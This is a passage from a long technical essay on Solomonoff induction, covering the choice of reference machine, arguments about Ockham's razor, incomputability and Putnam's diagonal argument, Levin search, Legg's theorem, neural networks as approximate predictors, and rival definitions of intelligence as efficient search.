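Rathmanner and Hutter argue that AIXI, the ideal agent that acts on Solomonoff's forecasts, would perform as well as possible in any environment. The error bounds support only part of that claim, because they apply to forecasts of the data the agent receives, not to forecasts of what would have happened if it had acted differently.

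*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies agents that learn alongside each other, restates the convergence theorem for data from a computable source. The theorem may not cover a game in which two Solomonoff predictors try to outguess each other, because no program can compute either player's forecasts.

### Who chooses the machine?

If U and V are universal machines, some program of length c bits makes U imitate V. Putting those c bits in front of any program for V gives a program for U that does the same thing. The complexity of any string on U is therefore at most c bits more than its complexity on V. The same argument works in the other direction, with a different constant. This is the *invariance theorem*. For prediction, it means that changing the machine raises the limit on mistakes by at most a constant, however long the data.

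However, the constant has no upper limit, and one can easily design a machine for which it is about a million. In this example, 0 stands for a day when the sun rises and 1 for a day when it doesn't. The machine counts the 1s at the start of its input. If it finds k of them before the first 0, and k is less than a million, it prints 10,000 × (k + 1) zeros followed by endless 1s. If the input starts with a million 1s, it treats the rest as an ordinary machine would. The machine is universal because every ordinary program still works with a million 1s in front.

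Half of all inputs to this machine start with 0, so half of the prior weight goes to the hypothesis that the sun will first fail to rise on day 10,001. After 10,000 sunrises, or about 27 years, the machine's version of M gives an even chance that there will be no sunrise the next day. When the sun does rise, half of the weight disappears, and half of what remains belongs to the program that predicts failure on day 20,001. This happens a million times over 27 million years. The theorems still hold throughout, but their limits have become useless:

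| A source with 1,000 bits on the ordinary machine | Ordinary machine | Perverse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Length of its description | 1,000 bits | up to 1,001,000 bits |
| Limit on wrong guesses, without noise | about 1,000 | about 1,001,000 |
| Limit on total squared error | about 347 | about 347,000 |

Rathmanner and Hutter dismiss such machines as pathological. They suggest that a machine is natural if a short program can imitate it on an agreed reference machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on the reference machine, and that looking for the most natural one would be circular.

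Their test would not exclude the machine in the example, because its rules are simple enough for a short program to imitate it. They also assume that any natural machine can imitate any other with a short program. The machine in the example fails this condition, since it needs a million extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, but other strange machines meet it. One is an ordinary machine altered to reverse every symbol it prints after the trillionth. A trillion is easy to specify, so the altered and ordinary machines can each imitate the other with a short program. Yet if the data so far are a trillion zeros, the altered machine's version of M strongly favours a 1 next. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". Something is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet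 observed. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about the next one.

Rathmanner and Hutter also defend Solomonoff induction by proposing to put existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, in front of the data. The choice of machine matters less as the string gets longer, so with this knowledge included it should matter little even for a new problem. This works if someone chose the machine before the knowledge existed. But a person who knows the length of the added text can choose a machine that starts reversing symbols just after that text ends.

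Sterkenburg similarly points out that the order of the choices matters. If you fix two machines and let the data grow, the average complexity per symbol on the two machines converges, but if you fix the data first, you can choose machines that give the data probabilities differing by any factor. Solomonoff long considered the dependence on a machine a serious flaw. According to Sterkenburg's 2016 paper, he later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective but necessary way to put prior information into the method.

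### Does it justify Ockham's razor, or induction?

Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of inductive inference. Their main evidence is the error bounds, but they also rely on how the method treats general laws. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all proportions of black balls in an urn as equally likely at the start, so any exact proportion, including 100 per cent, has a prior probability of zero, and drawing more black balls can never raise it. In Solomonoff's mixture, simple laws such as "all ravens are black" start with positive weight. If a computable source produces only black ravens, the probability of the law approaches 1.

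They also have an answer to David Hume, who argued that induction assumes the future will resemble the past and that only induction could support this assumption. Their limit on future errors doesn't need this assumption. If the future is very different, the data so far help little in describing the source, and the limit is higher.

In a 2016 paper, Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument for Ockham's razor from textbooks and other writings. Its premises are that Solomonoff's predictors prefer continuations that make the data more compressible, and that these predictors converge on the truth for every computable source. The conclusion is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

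Sterkenburg objects that both premises describe the same assumption. He relies on a 2013 proof by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that the coin-flip predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all "effective" sources, with effective weights. An effective source is one whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. Using Solomonoff's predictors therefore means assuming that the source is effective, and they predict well when it is. Every Bayesian mixture predicts well when its assumption is true, so the success of Solomonoff's predictors gives no special support to simplicity.

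The sunrise machine supports his case. Its predictor also favours whatever the machine can compress, and the same theorems show that it converges on the truth for every computable source, but nobody would call its preference for failed sunrises a preference for simplicity. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* reports that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter also proved that some predictors have the same optimality properties without being Solomonoff priors.

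A defender can reply that simplicity determines how fast the method learns, even if convergence doesn't depend on it. The limit is about ten mistakes for a 10-bit source and about a thousand for a 1,000-bit source. But the weights can't add up to more than 1, so giving short programs more weight leaves less for long ones. This helps overall only if the world's sources tend to be simple, which is what critics of Occam's razor want shown. Rathmanner and Hutter add that any other reasonable prior gives about the same limits or weaker ones, though "about" here means up to a constant that depends on the machine.

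The theorems do support a different rule, which is to give some weight to every hypothesis you can. Sterkenburg thinks the proofs depend on this breadth, which he sees as closer to Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the data than to Ockham's preference for simple ones.

Hume's problem of induction also remains for any particular prediction. Even if a predictor will make at most 1,000 mistakes in an endless future, tomorrow's forecast could be one of them. Neth points out that after any finite number of green emeralds, the theorems give no reason to expect the next one to be green rather than grue.

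### Neth's dilemma

Neth is willing to set the short run aside. His main argument is that two standard defences of the method seem reasonable separately but not together.

Defenders respond to the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary by appealing to convergence. The versions of M for any two machines dominate each other, so neither rules out anything that the other allows. Their forecasts therefore merge with probability 1 as the data grow, by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Critics also complain that nobody can compute M, and defenders point out that computable approximations exist.

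The approximations need not converge. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that any computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may do this for different sequences. Neth illustrates this with a forecaster who treats every symbol as the toss of a fair coin and another who is certain that every symbol will be 0. If the data are all zeros, the first will always put the probability that the next symbol is 0 at 50 per cent, and the second at 100 per cent. A theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart covers less extreme cases. If one forecaster gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to a future in which shared evidence drives the two towards complete disagreement.

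Defenders must therefore choose between M and an approximation. With M, the influence of the machine fades, but nobody can use the method. An approximation is usable, but a gruesome choice of machine may affect its forecasts forever. Defenders could restrict themselves to approximations that share the same blind spots, but Neth answers that this would rule out some computable sequences in advance, and the method was meant to avoid such assumptions.

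Neth grants that someone would escape the dilemma if they adopted M itself as their prior and treated the approximation as a tool for working out what they believe, much as people use a calculator for sums they can't do in their heads. But he doubts that this is possible, since any physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. He admits that this depends on what it means for an agent to have a particular prior, which he leaves unsettled.

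Rathmanner and Hutter value M as a "gold standard" even if nobody can reach it. They compare it to chess, where searching every line to the end of the game would give perfect play. No computer can complete that search, yet programs that carried out a small part of it beat the world champion. But chess programs can be ranked by playing them against each other, without reference to the perfect search. Approximations to M can also be compared on real data, and a good record is a reason to use one, but not a reason to believe that it has M's guarantees, which no computable method can have in full.

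Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter adds that every computable method counts as an approximation to M for some choice of machine and computing limits, so the standard excludes none of them. He applies this to a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with randomly chosen settings tend to compute functions that a common compression algorithm can describe briefly, and who saw a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting as evidence of a particular bias in these networks, but he argues that a theory of universal prediction can't answer the useful question of which kinds of data suit that bias.

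## Can it be computed, and is it a search by trial and error?

Computers can get closer to M, the gold standard for prediction, by a simple method that Leike and Hutter (2015) describe in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. The computer runs all programs in parallel. Since there are infinitely many, it starts with one and adds another at each round, so that every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Whenever an n-bit program finishes printing the data x, the computer adds 2^(−n) to a running total. The total rises towards M(x) and never passes it, but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is.

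The uncertainty comes from programs that have not yet printed anything. If a 3-bit program has printed nothing for a billion steps, it might print the data on the next step and add an eighth to the total, or it might never print anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, which is known as the *halting problem*. If a program H could do this, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H's output is that D stops, and stops if H's output is that D runs forever. H is wrong about D either way. The same argument rules out a reliable test of whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print something.

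### A sequence that defeats the predictor

The halting problem explains why this particular method never finishes, and Leike and Hutter show that no other method can compute M's forecasts either. Suppose some program could. A slightly longer program could then print a sequence by computing the forecast at each step and printing the symbol that M makes less probable. Each printed symbol would at least halve the probability that M assigns to the sequence. But if the program that prints the sequence is 1,000 bits long, dominance allows only about 1,000 such halvings. The sequence would pass that limit soon after its thousandth symbol, which is a contradiction.

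No program can compute every forecast even to within one percentage point. If one could, each symbol would still multiply M by at most 0.51, and the contradiction would follow after about 1,030 symbols.

Hilary Putnam had already used this kind of construction, known as a *diagonal argument*, against Carnap, whose courses Solomonoff had attended. Carnap wanted to define the exact degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963), Putnam argued that no such definition could match a reasonably good human judge working without one. Sterkenburg sets out the argument's two conditions in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*: the predictor should eventually learn any pattern that a program can produce, and a program should be able to compute the predictor's forecasts. Putnam proved that no predictor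 of Carnap's kind can meet both.

A simple predictor might guess whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guess 1 when the two are level. It starts by guessing 1, so Putnam's sequence starts with 0. It then guesses 0, and the next symbol is 1. The symbols are now level, so it guesses 1 again and the sequence continues with 0. The sequence simply alternates, 010101 and so on, but this predictor gets every symbol wrong. Its designer could add a check for alternating symbols, but the improved predictor would be another program, and it would get every symbol of a different sequence wrong.

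Putnam concluded that there can be no "cleverest possible" learning machine. He also found it incredible that a formula could replace scientific theories. If Carnap's project worked, he wrote, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". He offered a rival method that uses theories. Scientists propose hypotheses one after another and always rely on the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually settle on it permanently.

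Sterkenburg replies that this method has the same problem. If a program supplies the proposals, the program and the method together are a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument provides a sequence that defeats it. If the proposals come from outside, a Bayesian could also add hypotheses from outside. Sterkenburg's reply seems right, and it extends to people. If a program can compute what a brain does, some computable sequence would defeat the best human scientist too, so the argument does not favour people over machines.

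M meets Putnam's first condition only because it fails the second. There is a sequence in which every term is the opposite of M's prediction, but no program can print it, so the guarantee for computable sequences does not cover it.

### Answers that may change without warning

Two years later, Putnam returned to computability and asked what problems a computer could solve if it were free to revise its answers. He and the mathematician E. Mark Gold published separate papers on this in the same issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered programs that produce an endless series of guesses. Such a program solves a problem "in the limit" if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, considered machines that print "yes" or "no" and may change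 the answer any finite number of times. In both cases, nothing signals that the answer has changed for the last time.

The halting problem is solvable in this sense. The computer prints "no" and starts running the program. If the program ever stops, the computer prints "yes". It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always correct. But someone who has seen "no" for a year can't tell whether the answer will change.

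Putnam described such questions as decidable by "empirical" means, because a person who always trusts the latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes, but can never be sure of having made the last one. He proved that these are exactly the questions an ordinary program could settle if it could look up whether any given program halts. He called them "trial and error" predicates, but the term refers only to how the answers behave over time. The computer doesn't have to generate candidates and keep the better ones.

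Leike and Hutter place Solomonoff's forecasts in this class, which they call *limit computable*. Running all programs in parallel is an *anytime algorithm* for them, meaning that one can stop it at any moment and read off a provisional forecast. This forecast will be close to the correct one if the computer has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

The forecasts behave worse than the running total for M, which only ever rises. A forecast is one rising total divided by another, so it can move in either direction. Suppose the data are 01010101 and three programs reproduce them, at very different speeds:

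| What has just happened | Running total for M(01010101) | Provisional forecast for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A fast 12-bit program has printed the data and then a 1 | 1/4,096 | 0 |
| The 5-bit program "repeat 01" has printed the data and then a 0 | 129/4,096 | 0.992 |
| A slow 4-bit program has printed the data and then a 1 | 385/4,096 | 0.332 |

Someone who stopped the computer at the second stage would be almost certain of a 0, when the correct forecast favours a 1.

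Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approach M's forecasts steadily from below, and Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter gives a short proof. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a sequence. We write 1s until the program's rising estimate for another 1 passes one half, which must happen eventually because M learns to predict endless 1s. The estimate only rises towards the true forecast, so that forecast must also be above one half. We then write a 0, followed by more 1s until the estimate passes one half again, then another 0, and so on. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable and M's forecasts should converge on it. But M favours a 1 before each of the infinitely many 0s, which is a contradiction.

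Programs that eventually stop printing never help M predict the next symbol for long, but Leike and Hutter show that leaving them out can make M harder to compute. For some universal machines, the version without them is not even limit computable, because no program can identify the programs that print forever. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), they show that AIXI, which chooses actions as well as predicting, is not limit computable either, though a version that comes arbitrarily close to the best choices is limit computable.

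A forecaster who relies on limit computability must still decide when to stop computing and issue a forecast. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make the decision, no computer can produce the forecasts. Putnam allowed a finite number of mistakes, but a forecaster may have to act on one of them.

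### Levin search

A more modest task is to find one program that solves a given problem, when solutions are easy to check. The problem might be, for example, to reproduce some data or factor a large number. Trying programs one at a time would fail, because the first one that ran forever would block the rest. Leonid Levin, who gave M its first exact definition, found a method that avoids this, which Özkural (2011) explains in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*.

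The search proceeds in rounds, each with a budget of T steps. A program of n bits gets T/2^n steps, so a 10-bit program gets twice as many as an 11-bit one. As long as no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to no more than T. If no program solves the problem, the budget doubles and the next round begins.

Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem in 128 steps, and the first round has a budget of one step. The program gets its 128 steps in the round with a budget of 131,072. The earlier rounds used 131,071 steps in total, so the search ends within 262,143 steps. Someone who already knew which program to run would have needed only 128. In general, the number of steps is about 2^length × running time, up to a small constant factor that Özkural gives as two.

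| Length of the program | Its own running time | Cost of finding it | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,000 steps | about 10^6 steps | a thousandth of a second |
| 30 bits | 1,000 steps | about 10^12 steps | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 1,000 steps | about 10^21 steps | 36,000 years |
| 400 bits | 1,000 steps | about 10^123 steps | about 10^107 years |

Levin search is slower than any given algorithm for the problem by at most a fixed factor, however large the problem, because that algorithm is itself a program on the list and gets its share of the running time. But the factor is about 2^length, where length is the algorithm's length in bits, so the search is infeasible if the algorithm is even a few hundred bits long. Özkural notes that finding a 400-bit algorithm this way is impossible in the observed universe.

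The search is almost completely blind, because its only guide is a fixed preference for short programs and the failure of one program has no effect on what it tries next. Solomonoff proposed to change this by letting the machine reuse parts of earlier solutions. Suppose a 60-bit program consists of two 30-bit halves, and the first solves an easier problem. A machine that solves the easier problem first and stores the answer needs about 10^12 steps for each half, plus a little extra for the few bits that refer to the stored half. That is roughly a billion times fewer steps than finding all 60 bits at once.

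Özkural tested the idea on six simple problems in which the machine had to work out a mathematical function from examples. The whole series took 245 seconds with reuse and 7,150 seconds without it. For the fourth power of a number, the machine found a program that squares the number and then squares the result, and reuse made that search 272 times faster.

These problems were tiny, and the speed-up depends on the order in which the machine is given them. Reusing earlier solutions helps in the same way as the clicks in the worn lock, which let the thief set one wheel at a time. If no easier problem had the first 30 bits as its solution, the machine would have to find all 60 bits together.

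### Is Solomonoff induction brute-force search?

Writers on online AI forums have argued over whether Solomonoff induction is brute-force search. Those who say it is point out that the method tests every program against the data, which is what "brute force" means in computer science. They add that brute force is the best approach only if a failed candidate reveals nothing about where the good ones are, which is rare in real problems. Their opponents reply that the mathematical definition doesn't specify an algorithm.

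The opponents are right that M is not a search, either blind or guided. M is a sum over programs, which is a quantity and does not generate or test anything. The area under a curve is also a quantity. A person can estimate it by counting squares on graph paper, but for many curves a formula gives the area without any counting.

The other side is right that the obvious ways to approximate M are trial and error within a computation. Running all programs in parallel and Levin search are both enumerations, and both are nearly blind. M also has no equivalent of the formula for an area, because the diagonal argument rules out any method that computes M.

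The dispute matters because some people treat the ideal as a starting point for building a real thinking machine. Yudkowsky's dialogue on Arbital defends a version of this view using the history of chess. In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. Around 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine with enormous computing power could play perfectly by searching every line of play to its end, and how one with less could play fairly well by looking a few moves ahead. On this view, a solution that needs unlimited computing power is progress because it clarifies what the task is, and efficiency can come later.

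The commenter gjm disputed the comparison when the dialogue reappeared on the forum LessWrong as *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021). Chess never needed infinite computation, because the number of possible games is finite (another commenter cites an estimate of about 10^120). Shannon could have built a machine that looked only a move or two ahead. It would have played badly, but it could still have beaten some beginners, and that was enough to refute Poe. Someone who doubts that machines can reason about evidence has a better reply to Solomonoff, which is that no possible technology could run his method.

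In gjm's finite version of the method, the computer at stage N runs every program of up to N bits for up to N steps and predicts from those that fit the data. gjm says that even a computer made of the whole observable universe would be too small for this, unless N were so small that the results were useless. It would also be impossible to say how far the forecasts were from M's, because a short program that had printed nothing so far might later turn out to be a good one. If the weights also penalised slow programs, the possible error would have a known limit that shrank as computing increased, but the target would no longer be M.

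Another commenter, NunoSempere, objected that a small version can be useful, citing the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where people look up the first few terms of a sequence to find a rule that might produce it. The encyclopedia is a good example of prediction from a stock of simple rules, but mathematicians supplied those rules, mostly by doing mathematics, so it doesn't show that enumerating programs would have found them.

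A third commenter, John_Maxwell, asked whether chess is a typical case. One can sort a list by trying every possible order until one is sorted, but ten items have about 3.6 million orders, and twenty have more than 10^18. Practical sorting methods instead compare items and use each result to decide what to do next. A reply argued that even the wasteful method is a big advance on not knowing how to sort at all.

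Both comments seem correct, and together they limit what one can infer from Solomonoff induction. Sorting a list by trying every order makes it clear what a sorted list is, and M similarly specifies what a good forecast would be, relative to a chosen machine. Neither shows how an efficient method works. Chess programs grew out of Shannon's search, but sorting methods did not grow out of trying every order. One therefore has to study real predictors, and not just the definition of M, to learn whether they resemble an enumeration of programs.

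### Legg's theorem

M cannot be computed, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that no computable method is almost as elegant and almost as general. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and says that a predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. He then asks how complicated a predictor must be to learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can print.

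A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits needs about n bits itself. The proof reuses Putnam's construction. A program can print a sequence that defeats a given predictor using only the predictor's code and a short instruction to do the opposite of each guess. If the predictor has 1,000 bits and the instruction has 50, the sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore can't learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,050 bits, and one that learned every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits would need almost a million bits itself.

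A predictor must be complex to learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity, but a simple predictor can still learn some complicated sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, even if a million patternless digits come first.

Legg also shows that predictors of roughly the minimum size exist. In his construction, the extra bits store a number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits go on printing forever. At each step the predictor runs all of these short programs until h of them have printed enough symbols, then predicts from one that fits the data. Once the data are long enough, only programs that print forever get that far, so the predictor can stop at h without waiting for the rest. The number h takes about n bits to write down, and no general method can calculate it. The predictor is strong because h gives it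 answers to halting questions that it could not have learned from the data.

Legg's second theorem is that, in any consistent system of mathematical axioms rich enough to state the claim, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to a given complexity once that complexity is high enough, even though such predictors exist. Suppose a program searches all possible proofs for one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, then prints that predictor. The program might be 1,000 bits long, plus about 30 bits to specify the number one million. If it succeeded, those 1,030 bits would completely describe the predictor. But by the first theorem, the predictor needs almost a million bits, so the search never succeeds and no such proof exists. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices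 of axioms and machine.

Legg infers that, past a certain level of generality, researchers will have to develop predictors mostly by experiment, because the theory will be too hard to work with. He extends the results to agents that learn to act for rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. Some readers have concluded more broadly that powerful AI can only be an experimental science.

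The theorems don't support this broader conclusion, and another of Legg's results shows why. Suppose some program prints a sequence and, from some point on, always reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. One short, fixed predictor learns every such sequence. After n symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts from the first one that fits. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore ones whose programs repeatedly take 2^n steps or more to reach the nth symbol. When n is 100, that is about 10^30 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute. So a predictor that failed on all of them might never make an extra mistake on data anyone will meet.

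If no proof can establish that a predictor is this strong, no finite series of tests can either. Learning in Legg's sense permits any finite number of mistakes, so a predictor that has failed a million times may still learn the sequence, and one with a perfect record may later start failing. A proof could still establish something weaker and more useful, such as a limit on the predictor's errors over a narrower class of sequences.

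AI research is largely experimental, but for more ordinary reasons. Sterkenburg mentions one of them, which is that classical learning theory seems unable to explain why large neural networks do so well on data they haven't seen. Legg accepts that the way forward is to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and to ask how fast a predictor learns as well as whether it ever does. His theorems don't settle how much mathematics could achieve with this approach.

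### Training networks on random programs

A neural network makes predictions by passing its input through layers of simple calculations, whose settings it learns in training. It doesn't list programs and test them. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to bring such networks closer to Solomonoff induction by training them on the output of random programs. Sterkenburg cites their work as an example of the usual way to make the ideal computable, which is to limit quantities such as the number of steps each program may run.

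If coin flips determine the bits of each program, the programs' outputs appear in the training data in proportion to Solomonoff's weights. In the earlier example with two programs, a 0 follows 01010101 about 128 times for every time a 1 does. A network that minimises its average log loss on such data forecasts a 0 with probability 128/129, or about 0.992. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the forecasts would match those of the time-limited version of M.

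Such a network would approximate the weighted average of all programs' predictions without running any of the programs when it makes a forecast. An enormous sample of them would already have run to generate the training data. This complicates the dispute about brute force, because someone who examined only the finished network would find no enumeration of programs.

Because of the same factor of 2^length, a given 60-bit program turns up about once in 10^18 samples, so a network will almost certainly never see its output in training. The network can predict that output only if it has learned something general from shorter programs. Experiments can test whether networks do this and how far it extends.

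In work published in 2025, researchers examined whether networks approximate Solomonoff induction without special training data. Young and Witbrock argue in *Transformers as Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* that transformers, the type of network behind large language models, do. Mingard and colleagues studied a much simpler type of network, which computed functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. They found that randomly set networks were more likely to compute simple functions. The probability of a given function fell roughly by half for each extra bit in its description, as Solomonoff's weights do.

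However, Mingard and colleagues measured description length with a method related to Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated stretches. A short program can print any number of digits of pi, but the digits contain too little repetition for such a method to shorten them. A preference for what Lempel–Ziv compresses is therefore much narrower than a preference for what short programs can print. A network of this type also performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so unlike M, it gives no weight to rules that need more.

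Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation to M for some choice of machine and limits. This objection is strongest when someone chooses the machine after seeing the network. It is weaker against the 2024 work, which fixes the source of the random programs before training. Researchers can then calculate the limited version of M for small cases and measure how far the network's forecasts are from it. A close match would show that the network had learned to predict that machine's output. Researchers would still need separate evidence that text, images or the weather resemble the output of random programs on that machine.

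## Which definitions of intelligence let trial and error in?

A trained network and a computer that enumerates programs could make the same forecasts, but only the computer would search while making them. Under some definitions of intelligence, the two would be equally intelligent because only results count. Other definitions take account of the resources used to get the results, how much help the system had in advance, or how it works inside.

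Four cases show how the definitions differ. Natural selection is trial and error in the world, without foresight. Exhaustive search tries every candidate, either in the world or inside a computation. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess. An ideal Solomonoff predictor gives M's forecasts exactly, which no computer can do, and takes no actions.

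### Twenty bits of optimisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposes a way to measure a process by its results alone. You rank all possible outcomes by what the process prefers, then count those at least as good as the one it reached. The share of such outcomes is the probability that a random choice would have done as well. Optimisation power is the number of times you have to halve 1 to get that probability:

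optimisation power in bits = log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least this good).

A result that a random choice would match one time in eight takes 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million result takes about 20.

Suppose the target is a single number between 1 and 1,048,576 (2^20). Someone who tries the numbers in order needs about 524,000 trials on average. Someone else asks whether the target is in the upper half of the range, discards the half that doesn't contain it, and repeats this with what remains until one number is left, which takes 20 questions. Both hit the same target, so both exert 20 bits of optimisation.

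In a comment on the essay, Tim Tyler pointed out that the "best" algorithm by this measure is usually an exhaustive search, because the measure ignores evaluations, time and resources. Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing intelligence from optimisation power. He defines intelligence as *efficient optimisation*, which one could measure by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The halving method then achieves one bit per question, and exhaustive search about 0.00004 bits per trial.

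However, a searcher's efficiency reflects its method only if its rivals could have had the same feedback. Here, only the second searcher could ask about whole ranges of numbers and get a truthful answer. A lock that only opens or stays shut gives no such feedback, so no searcher could find its combination by repeatedly halving the range.

### Powerful but stupid

Yudkowsky uses efficiency to explain how evolution can be powerful and still "stupid by human standards". Human engineers cannot yet build a butterfly, but they use far less time and material than a global ecosystem of millions of species, and they are catching up fast.

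Yudkowsky also requires intelligence to work across many domains. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work, whereas a person can learn to do both by watching them. Deep Blue is also too narrow, since it can only play chess. Natural selection meets this requirement because it produced both the bee and the beaver. It does badly only on efficiency, because it tests designs by running millions of real experiments. Yudkowsky thinks a graduate student can do better by reasoning about whole classes of designs at once, without imagining quadrillions of experiments. The halving searcher similarly rules out half a million numbers with one answer.

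At one point Yudkowsky even describes evolution as design with zero intelligence. His definition doesn't support this, because a large number of bits divided by a huge quantity of resources is small but not zero. The ideal Solomonoff predictor would get zero, since its computing never ends.

The size of the number also depends on which resources one counts. Deep Blue and Kasparov had similar amounts of time for their moves, but Deep Blue used far more energy, so it was less efficient relative to Kasparov by energy than by time.

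Optimisation power also requires a ranking of outcomes, and one commenter objected that almost any behaviour optimises something if one is free to choose the preferences. Yudkowsky replied that attributing preferences to a system is worthwhile when they help predict what it will do. For example, it is much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves. In evolution, one gene variant can displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first. No consistent ranking fits this cycle, so Yudkowsky does not count it as optimisation.

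Tyler also objected that the word "efficient" is unnecessary, because the goal can include a limit on time or resources. Suppose the goal is to find the number within 100 trials. The halving method always succeeds, and exhaustive search succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. A definition then needs only a wide range of problems, some with such limits.

This works well for comparing machines that people have set the same task, but it changes the verdict on evolution. Optimisation power depends on the process's own preferences, and nothing in natural selection ranks a butterfly lower because it took longer to evolve. Counting speed judges evolution by our goal instead, and that is the main reason evolution then looks stupid.

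### Keeping the search from exploding

In 1976, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that the task of intelligence is to keep search manageable by choosing well what to try next. They held that a thinking system solves problems by generating, testing and modifying possible solutions, and that the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. If a chess position always offers 30 moves, looking six moves ahead means considering 729 million lines of play. A player who considers only the three most promising moves each time has 729 lines to examine.

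Newell and Simon illustrate the point with the equation AX + B = CX + D. They would not call it intelligent to try numbers for X until one worked. A better solver notices the unwanted CX on the right and subtracts it from both sides, then subtracts the unwanted B on the left from both sides, and then divides by A − C. They still count this as search, although it never makes a wrong step. Each step modifies the previous expression, and the difference between that expression and the desired form determines the modification.

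On Newell and Simon's account, intelligence reduces the number of trials needed, so it is not the opposite of trial and error. Exhaustive search has no intelligence in this sense. Natural selection, like the algebra solver, modifies earlier results instead of starting afresh, but its modifications are haphazard. Deep Blue evaluated positions to choose between lines of play, though it relied much more than a human player does on searching a large number of them. Newell and Simon reported that the strongest grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs of the time sometimes explored a million. Their account covers only systems with scarce computing resources, so it does not apply to the ideal Solomonoff predictor.

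### When partial credit helps

Whether natural selection can avoid the explosion depends on what raises its score. Suppose the target is now the one correct setting of 20 on–off switches, again giving 2^20 possibilities. A simple selector flips one switch at random, keeps the change unless the score falls, and repeats.

If the score is the number of correct switches and ten of the 20 are wrong at the start, the first improvement takes two flips on average. The last takes 20, because only one switch is still wrong. The whole search takes an average of 20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1 flips, or about 59.

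If only the complete solution scores any points, almost no flip changes the score, so the selector keeps every flip and moves through the settings at random. It needs about a million trials on average, more than trying every setting in order, because it often returns to settings it has already tried.

Partial credit can also steer the search away from the solution. Suppose the score is the number of wrong switches, except that the complete solution scores 21. The selector then keeps every change that makes another switch wrong until all 20 are wrong, and it stays there forever.

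| What earns credit | Average trials for the selector | Average trials for exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct switch | about 59 | about 524,000 |
| Only the complete solution | about a million | about 524,000 |
| Each wrong switch, or the complete solution | never succeeds | about 524,000 |

The selector follows the same rule in every row, so the differences come only from the scoring. Yudkowsky relies on the favourable case when he answers creationists who say that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. He agrees, but points out that natural selection accumulates chance improvements over billions of years. His answer is correct, and it requires a series of intermediate animals that also survive and reproduce.

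### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

David Wolpert and William Macready generalised this dependence on the problem in their 1997 *no-free-lunch theorems*. They proved that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average if every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates is equally likely.

Two switches, which have four settings, are enough to see why. If each setting scores either 0 or 1, there are 16 ways to assign the scores. Eight of these give a 1 to "both off". Among those eight, four give a 1 to "only the first on", which differs by one switch, and four give a 1 to "both on", which differs by two. A good score for one setting is therefore no reason to try its neighbours next. The same reasoning applies to 20 switches.

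Newell and Simon had similarly argued that when a problem's solutions lie at random among the candidates, no system can show more intelligence than another in solving it, although one might have better luck. They concluded that a system can show intelligence only if the problem has a pattern that the system can detect and act on.

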